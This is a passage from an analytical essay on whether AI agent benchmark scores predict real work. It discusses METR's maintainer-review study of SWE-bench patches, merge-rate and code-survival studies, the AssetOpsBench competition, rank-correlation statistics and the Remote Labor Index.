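| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
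| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks first by both the tests and the maintainers' decisions. GPT-5 ranks second by the tests but ties for last by the maintainers' decisions. The rank correlation between the two sets of time horizons is about 0.46, but with only five models the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.7 to 0.95, which is consistent with almost any relationship. The horizons are also uncertain because most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length and METR had to extrapolate. Opus 4 has a slightly higher merge rate than Claude 3.7 Sonnet but a shorter time horizon.

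The tests barely distinguish Opus 4, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5, which passed on 60, 61 and 63 issues, so a buyer had little reason to choose among them by score. The maintainers did see a difference in code quality, which the tests don't measure. A useful validity coefficient would need many more than five models, because with five, even an observed correlation of 0.9 would have a confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.99.

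### Whether merge rates were improving

METR fitted straight lines to the results by release date and found that corrected merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. The standard error is 5.5, so the difference is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. When METR dropped GPT-5 and kept only models that were leading when they came out, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. Merge rates rose more slowly than test scores for Sphinx and pytest, but faster for scikit-learn. METR treats the difference in trends as weak evidence. The gap between the test scores and merge rates themselves, however, appeared in all three projects and was still 20.6 points without GPT-5.

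The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* went much further, concluding from the same merge rates that language models hadn't improved at programming for over a year. The blogger compared a rising line, a single step up in late 2024 and a constant, fitting each with one language model left out and then using it to predict that model's merge rate. The constant predicted best, with an average squared error (Brier score) of 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for the step and 0.0129 for the line.

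The data can't support that. Taking the square roots of the three scores gives typical errors of 11.4, 10.8 and 10.0 percentage points, which hardly differ. The method also favours a constant when there is little data, because a line fitted to four points can miss badly when predicting a fifth at either end. Suppose five evenly spaced models each have about 6 points of random error in their measured merge rates, roughly what 95 issues would produce. The constant would then predict better on average unless the true rate rose by more than about 10 points from the first model to the last.

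Commenters on a forum copy of *Are LLMs not getting better?* objected that the five models include both flagship and cheaper products. METR's figures partly support this objection. Without GPT-5, merge rates rose almost as fast as test scores, and the Claude models' test scores roughly doubled over the period. Commenters also objected that the series stops before releases that many programmers considered a big step forward. This objection rests mostly on users' impressions, and METR's productivity trial showed that such impressions can be very wrong. The blogger accepted that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for later models.

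### Objections to the study

The most important objection is that the agents had no chance to revise their work. METR agrees and says better prompting or human feedback might fix many of the problems. The Decoder's *Half of AI written code that passes industry test would get rejected* goes further than METR's finding about first attempts, reporting that about half of the passing patches "would never get merged". Still, some rejections involved more than small details. Even when METR counted every test-passing patch that was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the models' corrected scores were only about half their test scores.

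The review also lacked the automated checks that projects normally run on new code. METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed tests and asked them to overlook tests missing from the patches, which favoured the models. But a functioning style checker could have alerted an agent to some of the faults that led to rejection.

Using old issues could bias the results in either direction. Models may remember the original fixes from training, which would raise their scores. Maintainers may also recognise a golden patch and accept it for that reason, which would make the models look worse by comparison. METR checked whether seeing the same issue several times made reviewers harsher or more lenient, and found no sign of either.

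All the patches came from a single harness, and its scores tended to be lower than those reported by the models' developers. METR guesses that this affected test scores and merge rates about equally. That may be wrong for a harness that makes the agent read a project's style rules, since following those rules affects maintainers' decisions more than test results. With so few reviewers, it is also hard to tell whether a large gap reflects a strict project or a strict reviewer. The corrected gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest, where one maintainer made every decision.

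### What a merge means in live repositories

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) tests whether better benchmark scores lead to more merged work. It uses GitHub's records, which contain millions of real decisions, unlike the hypothetical ones METR's maintainers made. In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. Hua tracked 297 Fable 5 users and compared changes in their merge rate with changes among 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but not Fable 5.

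Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also examined five model upgrades. After developers switched to the newer model, their merge rates changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2), although SWE-Bench Pro scores rose by 5 to 18 points in every upgrade for which both models had published scores.

The comparison is careful, but merging within a week is a poor criterion. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, developers had merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. Before the upgrades, developers were already merging 94.5% of their pull requests within a week, so a perfect model could have added only 5.5 percentage points. The typing test had the same problem of restricted range. Hua also looked at outcomes with more room to change, such as merges within an hour (about 75% beforehand)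 and the number of merges per week, and found no significant effect. However, the interval for weekly merges reaches +10.2%, so a useful gain is still possible.

Hua suggests that developers mostly give agents tasks that the older model could already do. If so, a benchmark of hard problems could measure a real improvement that makes little difference to the work people currently delegate. The results are good evidence that we shouldn't expect a higher score to lead to more merges, but they can't show whether independent reviewers would have preferred the newer models' code.

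Merge rates are also a poor way to rank agents. Two studies used versions of the same dataset, AIDev, but the order of the agents by merge rate differs between them. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests by five agents. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) covers 9,428 closed pull requests in popular Python projects.

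| Agent | Merge rate in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* | Merge rate in Mazloomzadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 90% |
| Cursor | 65% | 54% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 76% |
| Devin | 54% | 38% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 69% |

Maintainers' decisions depend heavily on where an agent sends its work. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, found that differences between repositories accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests take to resolve, after adjusting for the agent and the type of task. Rejections also varied more between repositories for agents than for people. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports that repositories accepted 37% of an agent's performance fixes if they had never seen the agent before, and 70% if they had already merged at least 20 of its pull requests. Projects also merge agents' documentation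 changes far more often than their bug fixes.

Comparing pull requests by the same developers helps control for differences between developers. In one of Hua's samples, the merge rate was 2.6 percentage points higher for pull requests naming Opus 4.8 than for those naming the higher-scoring Fable 5. Among pull requests from the same developer in the same repository, the difference fell to 0.9 points and was no longer significant. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a similar comparison, in which projects merged pull requests made with Claude Code less often than those the same developers wrote themselves.

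### Whether merged code lasts

What happens to code after a merge could be a better criterion than the merge itself, because code that nobody reviewed carefully may be merged and cause trouble later. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed code in 182 active repositories from May 2025 to May 2026. Later commits changed or removed agents' lines at 1.11 times the rate of human lines, which wasn't a significant difference. But agents' code had a 46% higher rate of corrective work, mostly bug fixes. Projects that merged more code without review also tended to have a heavier maintenance burden from agents' code.

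*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reached a result more favourable to agents. It compared agent and human code within 215 repositories and found that agents' lines were modified at 0.83 times the rate of human lines when every pull request counted equally. When every line counted equally, so that a few huge pull requests dominated the result, the difference was no longer significant.

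In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), Rahman, Begoug and Shihab then tested how much such choices matter. They compared Devin's code with human code across repositories in 22 ways. When they treated each line as independent evidence, 15 of the comparisons showed Devin's lines changing sooner than human lines. Only 3 did when they allowed for lines in the same repository changing together. They also found that the result on bug fixing depends on how researchers classify the later commits. Survival is a promising criterion, but researchers need to make these choices before they see the results. None of these studies compares survival with benchmark scores, so they can't validate a benchmark yet.

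### Current models

METR measured the 24-point gap on five models that are now more than a year old, using a benchmark that OpenAI has stopped reporting, so it shouldn't be subtracted from a current model's score. The reason for the gap is more likely to persist than its size, because tests still miss much of what maintainers care about.

Two newer benchmarks are meant to grade patches by maintainers' standards. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) cites METR's finding as a reason for building one of them. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had maintainers write tasks for their own projects and list the faults that would stop them merging a patch. A patch with any of these faults scores zero. In one task, agents had to send every warning in a program through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a multi-line warning but not for the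 rest. The program's output was correct, but the patch failed because the code could break if someone later changed the function.

On the harder version in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. The same two models led on the 100 difficult tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), with Opus 5.5 scoring 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. This benchmark also penalises faults that would make a maintainer refuse to merge the code. Current models can therefore meet such standards on some demanding tasks but still fail often.

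These percentages aren't merge rates, because both benchmarks give partial credit and use tasks chosen or designed to be hard. Cognition also has a commercial interest in the ranking, which includes its own model, SWE-2. Grading against a written list of faults may also give a different result from a maintainer's review of the code. To update METR's figure, researchers would need to have maintainers review new test-passing patches from current models, again mixed with human ones, and preferably let the agents respond to comments.

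## Whether rankings on a benchmark carry over

With only five models, METR couldn't tell whether SWE-bench Verified ranks agents correctly. Answering that question requires a validity coefficient, the correlation between benchmark scores and a criterion, for a larger set of agents.

### Computing a validity coefficient

Suppose a company scores six support agents on a benchmark and records the share of real tickets that each one resolves.

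| Agent | Benchmark score | Tickets resolved | Rank on benchmark | Rank at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 48% | 1 | 2 |
| B | 74% | 51% | 2 | 1 |
| C | 71% | 40% | 3 | 4 |
| D | 60% | 42% | 4 | 3 |
| E | 55% | 33% | 5 | 5 |
| F | 30% | 10% | 6 | 6 |

The usual correlation, Pearson's, depends on the size of the gaps between agents. It is 0.95 here, partly because F is far behind on both measures, and falls to 0.81 without F.

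Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, uses only the order. If d is the difference between an agent's two ranks and n is the number of agents, then without ties

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Agents A to D each differ by one place between the two rankings, so the sum of d² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24 ÷ 210, or 0.89. Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, compares the order of each pair of agents. The two rankings agree on 13 of the 15 pairs and disagree on 2, so τ is (13 − 2) ÷ 15, or 0.73. The share of pairs in the same order is (τ + 1) ÷ 2, in this case 87%.

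Researchers often prefer rank correlations because someone choosing an agent mainly needs the order. Rank correlations also don't require a linear relationship between benchmark scores and real results, and one extreme agent affects them less than it affects correlations of raw scores. But in a ranking, a half-point lead counts the same as a 20-point lead. If many agents have nearly equal scores, noise can change their order even though the differences don't matter to a buyer.

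### The AssetOpsBench competition

AssetOpsBench, developed largely at IBM, is a benchmark of 141 industrial maintenance tasks about equipment such as chillers (machines that cool large buildings). *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that the benchmark's developers ran in autumn 2025. Of the 149 teams that registered, only 24 achieved a public score above zero, and 11 received a final ranking in both parts.

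In the planning track, teams changed the prompt and code that turned a request into a plan, and the organisers' software carried out the plan. In the execution track, the organisers supplied the plan and teams changed the code that carried it out. Every entry used the same model, Llama 3 70B.

Teams could submit repeatedly, and a public leaderboard showed each submission's score on 11 tasks. The teams didn't see the tasks, only their scores and some feedback on what had gone wrong. Afterwards, the organisers ran each team's best entry in each track on 11 other tasks, which had not counted towards the public scores. *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, by Patel and colleagues, discusses the results and gives the 95% confidence intervals below.

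| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams compared | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.0% | 54.6% |
| Average hidden score | 42.7% | 53.2% |
| Rank correlation, public with hidden | 0.69 | −0.13 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.35 to 0.87 | −0.64 to 0.45 |

An appendix to the competition report gives a planning correlation of 0.62, not 0.69. The report doesn't explain the difference, but the two figures probably cover different sets of teams. The 0.69 is for 20 teams. The appendix doesn't give the number of teams for the 0.62, but it does give a p-value of 0.04 (the probability of a correlation at least this strong if there were no real relationship). A correlation of 0.62 would have a p-value of about 0.004 with 20 teams and 0.04 with 11. The report says it focuses on the fully ranked teams, and there are 11 of those. If the 0.62 is for those 11 teams, the interval around it runs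 from about 0.03 to 0.89, which includes 0.69, so the two figures don't conflict.

The planning results are reasonable evidence that the rankings partly carried over. The average score fell by 11 points, but some drop was likely, since the organisers chose each team's best public entry. The best of many attempts has usually benefited from some luck, which doesn't carry over to new tasks.

In the execution track, the public leader fell from 72.7% to 45.5% on the hidden tasks, and two teams rose from 45.5% to 63.6%. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues conclude that public execution scores do not predict hidden performance at all. That conclusion is too strong, because the interval for the correlation includes moderate positive values. The teams may also have differed too little in ability for the public leaderboard to rank them reliably.

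Each task was worth 9.1 points. Across all the logged runs, agents almost never completed three of the 11 public tasks and never completed four of the hidden ones, so in practice the ranking depended on about eight public tasks and seven hidden ones. If an agent had a 70% chance of passing each of eight tasks, its score would vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 12 points, which is more than the gap between many of the teams. By the attenuation formula, noise this large could hide a strong relationship.

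The planning leaderboard had a similar weakness at the top. One of the entries tied for the highest public score, 72.7%, was the organisers' starter template with only cosmetic changes. Another had a prompt about 12 times as long. The public tasks could not detect any advantage the longer prompt may have had.

The teams' ranking depended on the choice of tasks and weights. The final score counted public results twice as heavily as hidden ones. On the hidden tasks alone, with the official weights for the two tracks, the winning team would have scored 45.5% and the fourth-placed team 60.0%. A measure of textual similarity was supposed to make up 10% of the score, but it had almost no effect because it ran from 0 to 1 while everything else ran from 0 to 100. Putting it on the same scale would have swapped the top two teams.

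Even a perfect correlation between the public and hidden scores would have shown little about deployment, because the hidden tasks closely resemble the public ones. The published lists contain chillers in both sets, although the competition report at one point describes the hidden tasks as coming from unseen types of equipment. One public task asks for a summary of a machine's events in June 2020, and its hidden counterpart asks for the first week of the same month. The pairs average 0.83 on a measure of textual similarity where identical sentences score 1. An agent deployed in a factory would face new machines, faulty sensors and badly phrased requests from engineers, and someone would act on its answers.

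### Ranking agents by predictive validity

Patel and colleagues use the competition as evidence that leaderboards should stop ranking agents by average score. They propose ranking by "predictive validity", which they define as the correlation between agents' ranks on the benchmark's own tasks and their ranks on tasks that differ in some way. They describe three tests, from the smallest change to the largest:

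- **Held-out tasks.** The benchmark's designers split the tasks at random, keeping the same mix of categories in each part, and compare the agents' ranks on the two parts. Passing means little, but failing would be a serious problem.
- **Other subsets.** The designers rank agents on all but one type of task and test them on the remaining type, then repeat this for each type. This would show, for example, whether the best agents for chillers are also the best for hydraulic pumps.
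- **Reworded tasks.** The designers rephrase the request, rename the equipment ("Chiller 6" becomes "Unit-CHX-06"), express the dates differently or add irrelevant details. An agent that understands the task should do equally well.

A correlation belongs to a whole set of agents, so it can't be used directly to rank them. The proposal therefore includes a composite score for each agent, c:

PV(c) = α × Ȳ − β × σ − γ × IQR

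Ȳ is the agent's average score on the original tasks. σ is the standard deviation of its rank across the three tests, so it is high if the agent comes second in one and ninth in another. IQR is the interquartile range of its scores on individual tasks, which is the spread of the middle half. The weights α, β and γ are zero or more and add up to 1. The designers would use the held-out tasks to choose the weights that make the composite ranking best match the rankings on the other subsets and reworded tasks.

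Rewarding consistency is sensible, but the formula mixes scales, as the competition's scoring did. Ȳ is a fraction, while σ is a number of places. Suppose the three weights are equal and both agents have an IQR of 0.5. An agent that averages 0.70 and whose rank varies by 2 places gets (0.70 − 2 − 0.5) ÷ 3, or −0.60. A much weaker agent that averages 0.40 and varies by 1 place gets −0.37 and ranks higher. A very small β could compensate, but putting both terms on the same scale would be simpler.

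The IQR term causes another problem if tasks are pass or fail. An agent that passes 70% of them has an IQR of 1, the maximum, while one that passes 20% has an IQR of 0 and receives no penalty, because most of its results are the same. Patel and colleagues do say that neither the weights nor the form of the score is final.

They also set four conditions that a controlled study should meet, and promise to publish the position as refuted if it does not:

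- The rank correlation between the original tasks and the changed ones is below 0.85 in at least two of the three tests.
- In at least 10% of random splits, agents from the original top three drop out of the top five.
- Agents with higher average scores tend to have less stable ranks, with a correlation above 0.2.
- The top ten by the composite score and the top ten by average score have an overlap below 0.85, calculated as the number of agents in both lists divided by the number in either.

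Committing to these conditions in advance is good practice, but two of them are easy to meet. Two lists of ten agents that differ by only one agent share 9 of 11 names, an overlap of 0.82. The first condition could be met through noise alone, because if each set of tasks has a reliability of 0.8, the expected correlation between them is only 0.8, even when the agents' true order is identical. A fair test would compare the observed correlation with the maximum expected at that reliability.

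The proposal is untested. Patel and colleagues ran no new experiments, and say they have no data linking their rankings to real outcomes such as how often operators overrule an agent or how many incidents it prevents. All three tests stay within the benchmark and check whether rankings generalise to other test questions. That is necessary for predicting results at work, but far from enough to show that the rankings predict them.

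### Changing the benchmark, the tasks or the harness

Evidence from other benchmarks suggests that rankings survive some changes much better than others. Exgentic, a study by Bandel and colleagues, found the correlations of 0.32 to 0.85 between agents' rankings on six benchmarks that Patel and colleagues cite. At the top of that range, one benchmark is a fair guide to the order on another, but at the bottom it is a poor one. Bandel and colleagues concluded that current agent designs are tuned to particular kinds of task and don't generalise robustly.

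Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, made a much smaller change by using only some of a benchmark's tasks to predict agents' results on all of them. The study covered eight agent benchmarks, 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations. In each test, Ndzomga chose the tasks using one group of agents and predicted the results of others, such as agents with an unfamiliar harness or agents released later.

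With the best method of choosing tasks for each benchmark, the rank correlation between predicted and actual results stayed between 0.90 and 0.96. Predictions of the scores themselves were much less stable. Their R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every agent the average score, ranged from 0.54 to 0.90. On one web browsing benchmark, R² was negative for unfamiliar harnesses even though the rank correlation stayed above 0.90. Choosing the best method after seeing the results inflates these figures, but averages over all the methods show the same pattern, with rank correlations of 0.85 to 0.91 and R² of 0.46 to 0.74.

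A new harness that makes the chosen tasks easier for every agent inflates the predicted scores but may not change the agents' order. Ndzomga argues that rankings are therefore easier to defend than claims about absolute ability, and recommends testing new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed. This filter cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70%. Tasks that every agent passes or every agent fails can't help rank them. By the same standard, only three of AssetOpsBench's 11 public tasks and two of its hidden ones were useful for ranking the competition's entries.

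These high correlations don't show that benchmark rankings carry over to real work. The criterion was the full benchmark, which includes the chosen tasks, so some agreement was guaranteed. Exgentic's results are more relevant to a buyer, because a real job probably differs from a benchmark at least as much as two benchmarks differ from each other.

A new harness can change how models rank. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 30,000 task attempts on nine benchmarks. It estimated that the reliability of rankings was between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed combinations of model and harness, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the underlying models, because some models do better with one harness and others with another.

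Adding more tasks can't solve this problem. On the benchmark with the lowest figure, an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153. If the aim is to rank models across many kinds of work, it would help more to use several benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

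They also checked their rankings against four outside agent benchmarks. A simple average of the nine scores put about 73% of pairs of models in the same order as the outside benchmarks. An estimate that adjusted for harnesses and benchmarks put 89% in the same order. These results are promising, but three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models. In the smallest comparison, the interval for the simple average's τ runs from −0.52 to 0.85.

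### Too few agents, or agents that are too similar

Intervals this wide are the first of three statistical traps in studies of this kind. An investigator can calculate an approximate 95% interval for a correlation r by converting it to

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

then adding and subtracting 1.96 ÷ √(n − 3), where n is the number of agents, and converting the two results back. For the AssetOpsBench execution track, z is −0.13 and the margin is 1.96 ÷ √10, or 0.62. Converting −0.75 and 0.49 back gives the interval from −0.64 to 0.45.

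The table shows the interval around an observed correlation of 0.7.

| Number of agents | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 to 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.37 to 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.52 to 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.58 to 0.79 |

Most comparisons of agents with real outcomes have far fewer than 50 agents. Patel and colleagues base their calculations of statistical power on 80 pairs of ranks, about six times as many as the execution track provided. Even these intervals may be too narrow, because the formula assumes that the agents are independent, and ten agents built on two models provide less information than ten built on ten models.

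The second trap is range restriction, or comparing only agents of similar ability, as in the office that hired only fast typists. Let r be the correlation among all agents and u the spread (standard deviation) of benchmark scores in the selected group divided by the spread among all agents. The expected correlation in the selected group is

restricted r = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Suppose the correlation between benchmark scores and performance at the work is 0.8 among all agents, and the scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. A buyer considers only the leading agents, whose scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, so u, the ratio of the two standard deviations, is 0.4. The correlation among the leading agents is (0.8 × 0.4) ÷ √(1 − 0.64 + 0.64 × 0.16), or 0.32 ÷ 0.68, which is 0.47. The benchmark and the work are the same, but the correlation is lower because the leading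 agents' scores are closer together while the other influences on their performance vary as much as before.

The formula assumes that the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, and that the buyer selected agents by benchmark score. It can also be used in reverse to estimate the correlation among all agents from the correlation in a narrow group. The 0.47 is more useful to a company that would never consider a weak agent, while the 0.8 is more useful to a regulator who wants to separate weak systems from strong ones.

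A low correlation between rankings is especially likely in competitions where everyone uses the same model. The AssetOpsBench entries differed only in their prompts and code, so a low correlation there doesn't show that the benchmark would fail to distinguish between agents built on very different models.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compared language models' scores on four benchmarks within successive generations. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.90 among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 0.43 among four models from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer suggests that the later models had become more specialised, with some better at long reasoning and others at recall. Restricted range could also explain much of the fall, because the later models scored near the top of several of the benchmarks, and four models are too few to distinguish between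 these explanations.

### When newer models improve at everything

The third trap is comparing agents built on a mix of old and new models, which makes correlations too high. The old models will usually do badly at everything and the new ones well, so almost any two benchmarks will correlate.

Several studies have measured how closely language models' scores on different benchmarks are related. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews earlier work that found average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73 between benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single general factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores across 10 benchmarks and 156 models. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) combined benchmark results into a general measure of capability, which had a rank correlation of 0.88 with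 release date across 757 models and a correlation of 0.93 with a general index from Epoch AI. The paper acknowledges that nearly any competent measure would pass such checks.

Two benchmarks can correlate strongly just because newer models score higher on both. Suppose scores on a poetry benchmark and a bookkeeping benchmark each correlate at 0.88 with release date and otherwise have nothing in common. They would still correlate with each other at 0.88 × 0.88, or about 0.77. A developer could present that as evidence that the poetry benchmark predicts bookkeeping scores, but release date would predict them better.

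Incremental validity is therefore a harder and more useful test. An investigator asks whether the benchmark still predicts the criterion after taking general ability into account. One way is to calculate a partial correlation. If b is the benchmark, w is performance at work and g is a general measure of ability, the partial correlation is

(r_bw − r_bg × r_wg) ÷ √((1 − r_bg²) × (1 − r_wg²))

where r_bw is the correlation between the benchmark and work, and so on. If the benchmark correlates at 0.8 with work and both correlate at 0.85 with general ability, the result is (0.8 − 0.7225) ÷ (1 − 0.7225), or about 0.28. An impressive coefficient has become a modest one. With 20 agents, its interval would run from roughly −0.2 to 0.65, so the investigator couldn't be sure that the benchmark added anything.

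A benchmark without incremental validity can still be useful if it is cheaper or quicker to run than the general measure. But its scores don't support a claim that it measures something specific to the job.

### A test with commonsense benchmarks

In August 2026, Gevers and Daelemans carried out this kind of test in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*. They studied language models answering multiple-choice questions, not agents, but the design would suit agents too. They tested 23 openly available models from six families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on four well-known benchmarks of common sense: WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQA and Physical IQA. They also tested the models on a revised version of each benchmark, designed to fix faults in the original. They had helped write one of the revised versions, a paraphrase of WinoGrande.

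The criterion was performance on eight other tasks that should require common sense, such as recognising sarcasm, understanding indirect requests and identifying a character's false beliefs. Three more benchmarks, covering grammar, science, and mathematics and logic, served as controls for general ability.

The commonsense benchmarks were a poor guide for choosing a model. Their average rank correlations with the eight tasks ranged from 0.25 to 0.38 when measured by accuracy. A model's rank differed by about six places out of 23 between a benchmark and a task, and usually only about one model was in the top three on both.

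Some individual correlations were much higher. WinoGrande correlated at 0.88 with the false beliefs task, and several of the benchmarks predicted TRIP, a task about whether a sequence of physical events is plausible. But when Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size, model family and the three other benchmarks, and corrected for the number of tests, none of the partial correlations remained statistically significant.

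A second analysis was more favourable. The researchers fitted a predictor on five families of models and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each family. For false beliefs, model size and the control benchmarks alone predicted accuracy worse than a simple average, with an R² of about −0.28. Adding commonsense scores raised it to 0.48. For TRIP, R² rose from 0.04 to 0.45. The gain was smaller for a task about the unstated assumptions in a sentence, and predictions for sarcasm and for a test of social and emotional inference remained worse than the average.

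The two analyses are compatible. With 23 models and so many controls, only very large partial correlations would be significant, so the lack of significant ones doesn't show that the benchmarks add nothing. The predictions for unseen families suggest that the benchmarks do add something for two of the eight tasks. However, there were only six families, and Gevers and Daelemans treat those results as descriptive. They think false beliefs and TRIP may be easier to predict because these tasks closely resemble the benchmarks, which would make them weaker evidence about common sense in general.

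Most repaired versions of the benchmarks ranked the models in nearly the same order as the originals, and none was consistently better at predicting results on the other tasks. The paraphrased version of WinoGrande changed the order, but its correlation with false beliefs was 0.35, compared with 0.88 for the original. Removing faulty questions may make a score easier to interpret, but benchmark designers can't assume it improves criterion validity.

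The eight tasks were themselves short tests, some with fewer than 100 questions, so the study is no closer to real work than AssetOpsBench's hidden tasks are. A version of the study for agents would need a general index as the control, a real outcome as the criterion and preferably 50 or more agents from many developers. A good work benchmark could probably add something to a general index, since GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch AI's general index but differ clearly on Epoch's own work.

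## Tests made from the job itself

A work sample is a test made of actual pieces of a job and judged by the job's own standard, such as a typing test for typists. A benchmark of this kind still needs validation, even though its score is already close to the outcome people care about. Someone has to choose the pieces of work, set the conditions and judge the results in place of the client or employer, and any of these steps can make the score differ from performance on the job.

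### How the Remote Labor Index works

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design and game development. The researchers started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and advertised a job in each of the 43 they considered suitable. They paid the freelancers they hired an average of $41 per project for copies of past work. These freelancers, who had completed an average of 89 earlier jobs on Upwork, supplied just over 200 of the projects. The researchers commissioned a few more and got the rest from professionals whose work they had found online.

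Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the finished product made by a human professional. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took over 100 hours or cost more than $10,000. The average time, about 29 hours, matches the average for a random sample of Upwork jobs, which is good evidence that the projects are a realistic size. Many other benchmarks use much smaller pieces of work. For example, one GDPval task described in Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* is to write a single email.

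The projects are less representative in kind than in size. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, such as local photography, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. They also excluded projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, and anything that evaluators couldn't easily assess in a web browser, such as the server side of a website. The set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. The team acknowledges that an agent with a perfect score might still do worse than people at the excluded work.

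The freelancers' choices may also have shaped the set. People selling copies of past work probably offer projects that went well. They also supplied the briefs, which had to contain everything needed to finish the project, whereas a real client's first message is often vaguer.

Three evaluators judge each result by majority vote. They study the brief, the input files and the human's version, then ask whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. The agent succeeds if its version satisfies the brief at least as well as the human's. Its automation rate is the percentage of projects on which it succeeds.

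This standard is close to a client's, but a client also considers the price. Someone who paid $200 for a logo might have been happy with a slightly worse one for $5. Unlike the experts who grade GDPval, the evaluators know which version a human made, so prejudice against AI work could lower the scores.

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but almost all the work they judged was bad. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of results at random would agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). The majority votes are better evidence that the evaluators were recognising some of the same successes. If three evaluators each accepted 3% of results at random, a majority would accept only about 0.3%, while the actual majorities accepted between 0.8% and 2.5% for the six agents tested. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as agents' work gets more complex.

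The team first tried scoring each project against a rubric, a written list of criteria, but found that work could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design. Upwork did use rubrics for its own test, the Human+Agent Productivity Index. According to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*, the company took 322 jobs in which clients had accepted a freelancer's work and had expert freelancers write 5 to 20 criteria for each. A job counts as complete only if the agent meets every criterion marked as critical. A rubric makes it easier to see why a result failed, but it can only cover faults that its writer anticipated.

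### From 2.5% to 41.3%

In October 2025, the commercial agent Manus had the highest automation rate on the Remote Labor Index, 2.5%. Failures were often basic. In roughly 400 evaluations, 45.6% of the agents' results were poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete, 17.6% had corrupted or unusable files and 14.8% were inconsistent (a result could have several faults). One agent delivered an 8-second video instead of an 8-minute one. Others drew floor plans that didn't match the client's sketches, or a house that changed appearance from one view to the next. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and simple data visualisation.

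Scores this low are weak evidence of which agent is better. On 240 projects, 2.5% is six successes, and the weakest agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had two. Mazeika and colleagues therefore had evaluators compare pairs of agents' results and choose the one closer to acceptable. They turned these choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. They fixed the human professionals' rating at 1,000. Manus had 509 points and Gemini 411, which implies that evaluators would prefer Manus's result in about 64% of comparisons. Pairwise comparisons can show progress long before an agent finishes many projects, but a client who needs a finished product still can't use a result that is only closer to acceptable.

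Thirteen months later, scores were much higher. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable 5.2, working at high effort, scored 41.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. With 240 projects, the standard error of Fable 5.2's score is about 3 percentage points, so neither the rise since 2025 nor its lead is likely to be due to chance. The projects also vary enough that an agent can't have improved this much by mastering one narrow skill.

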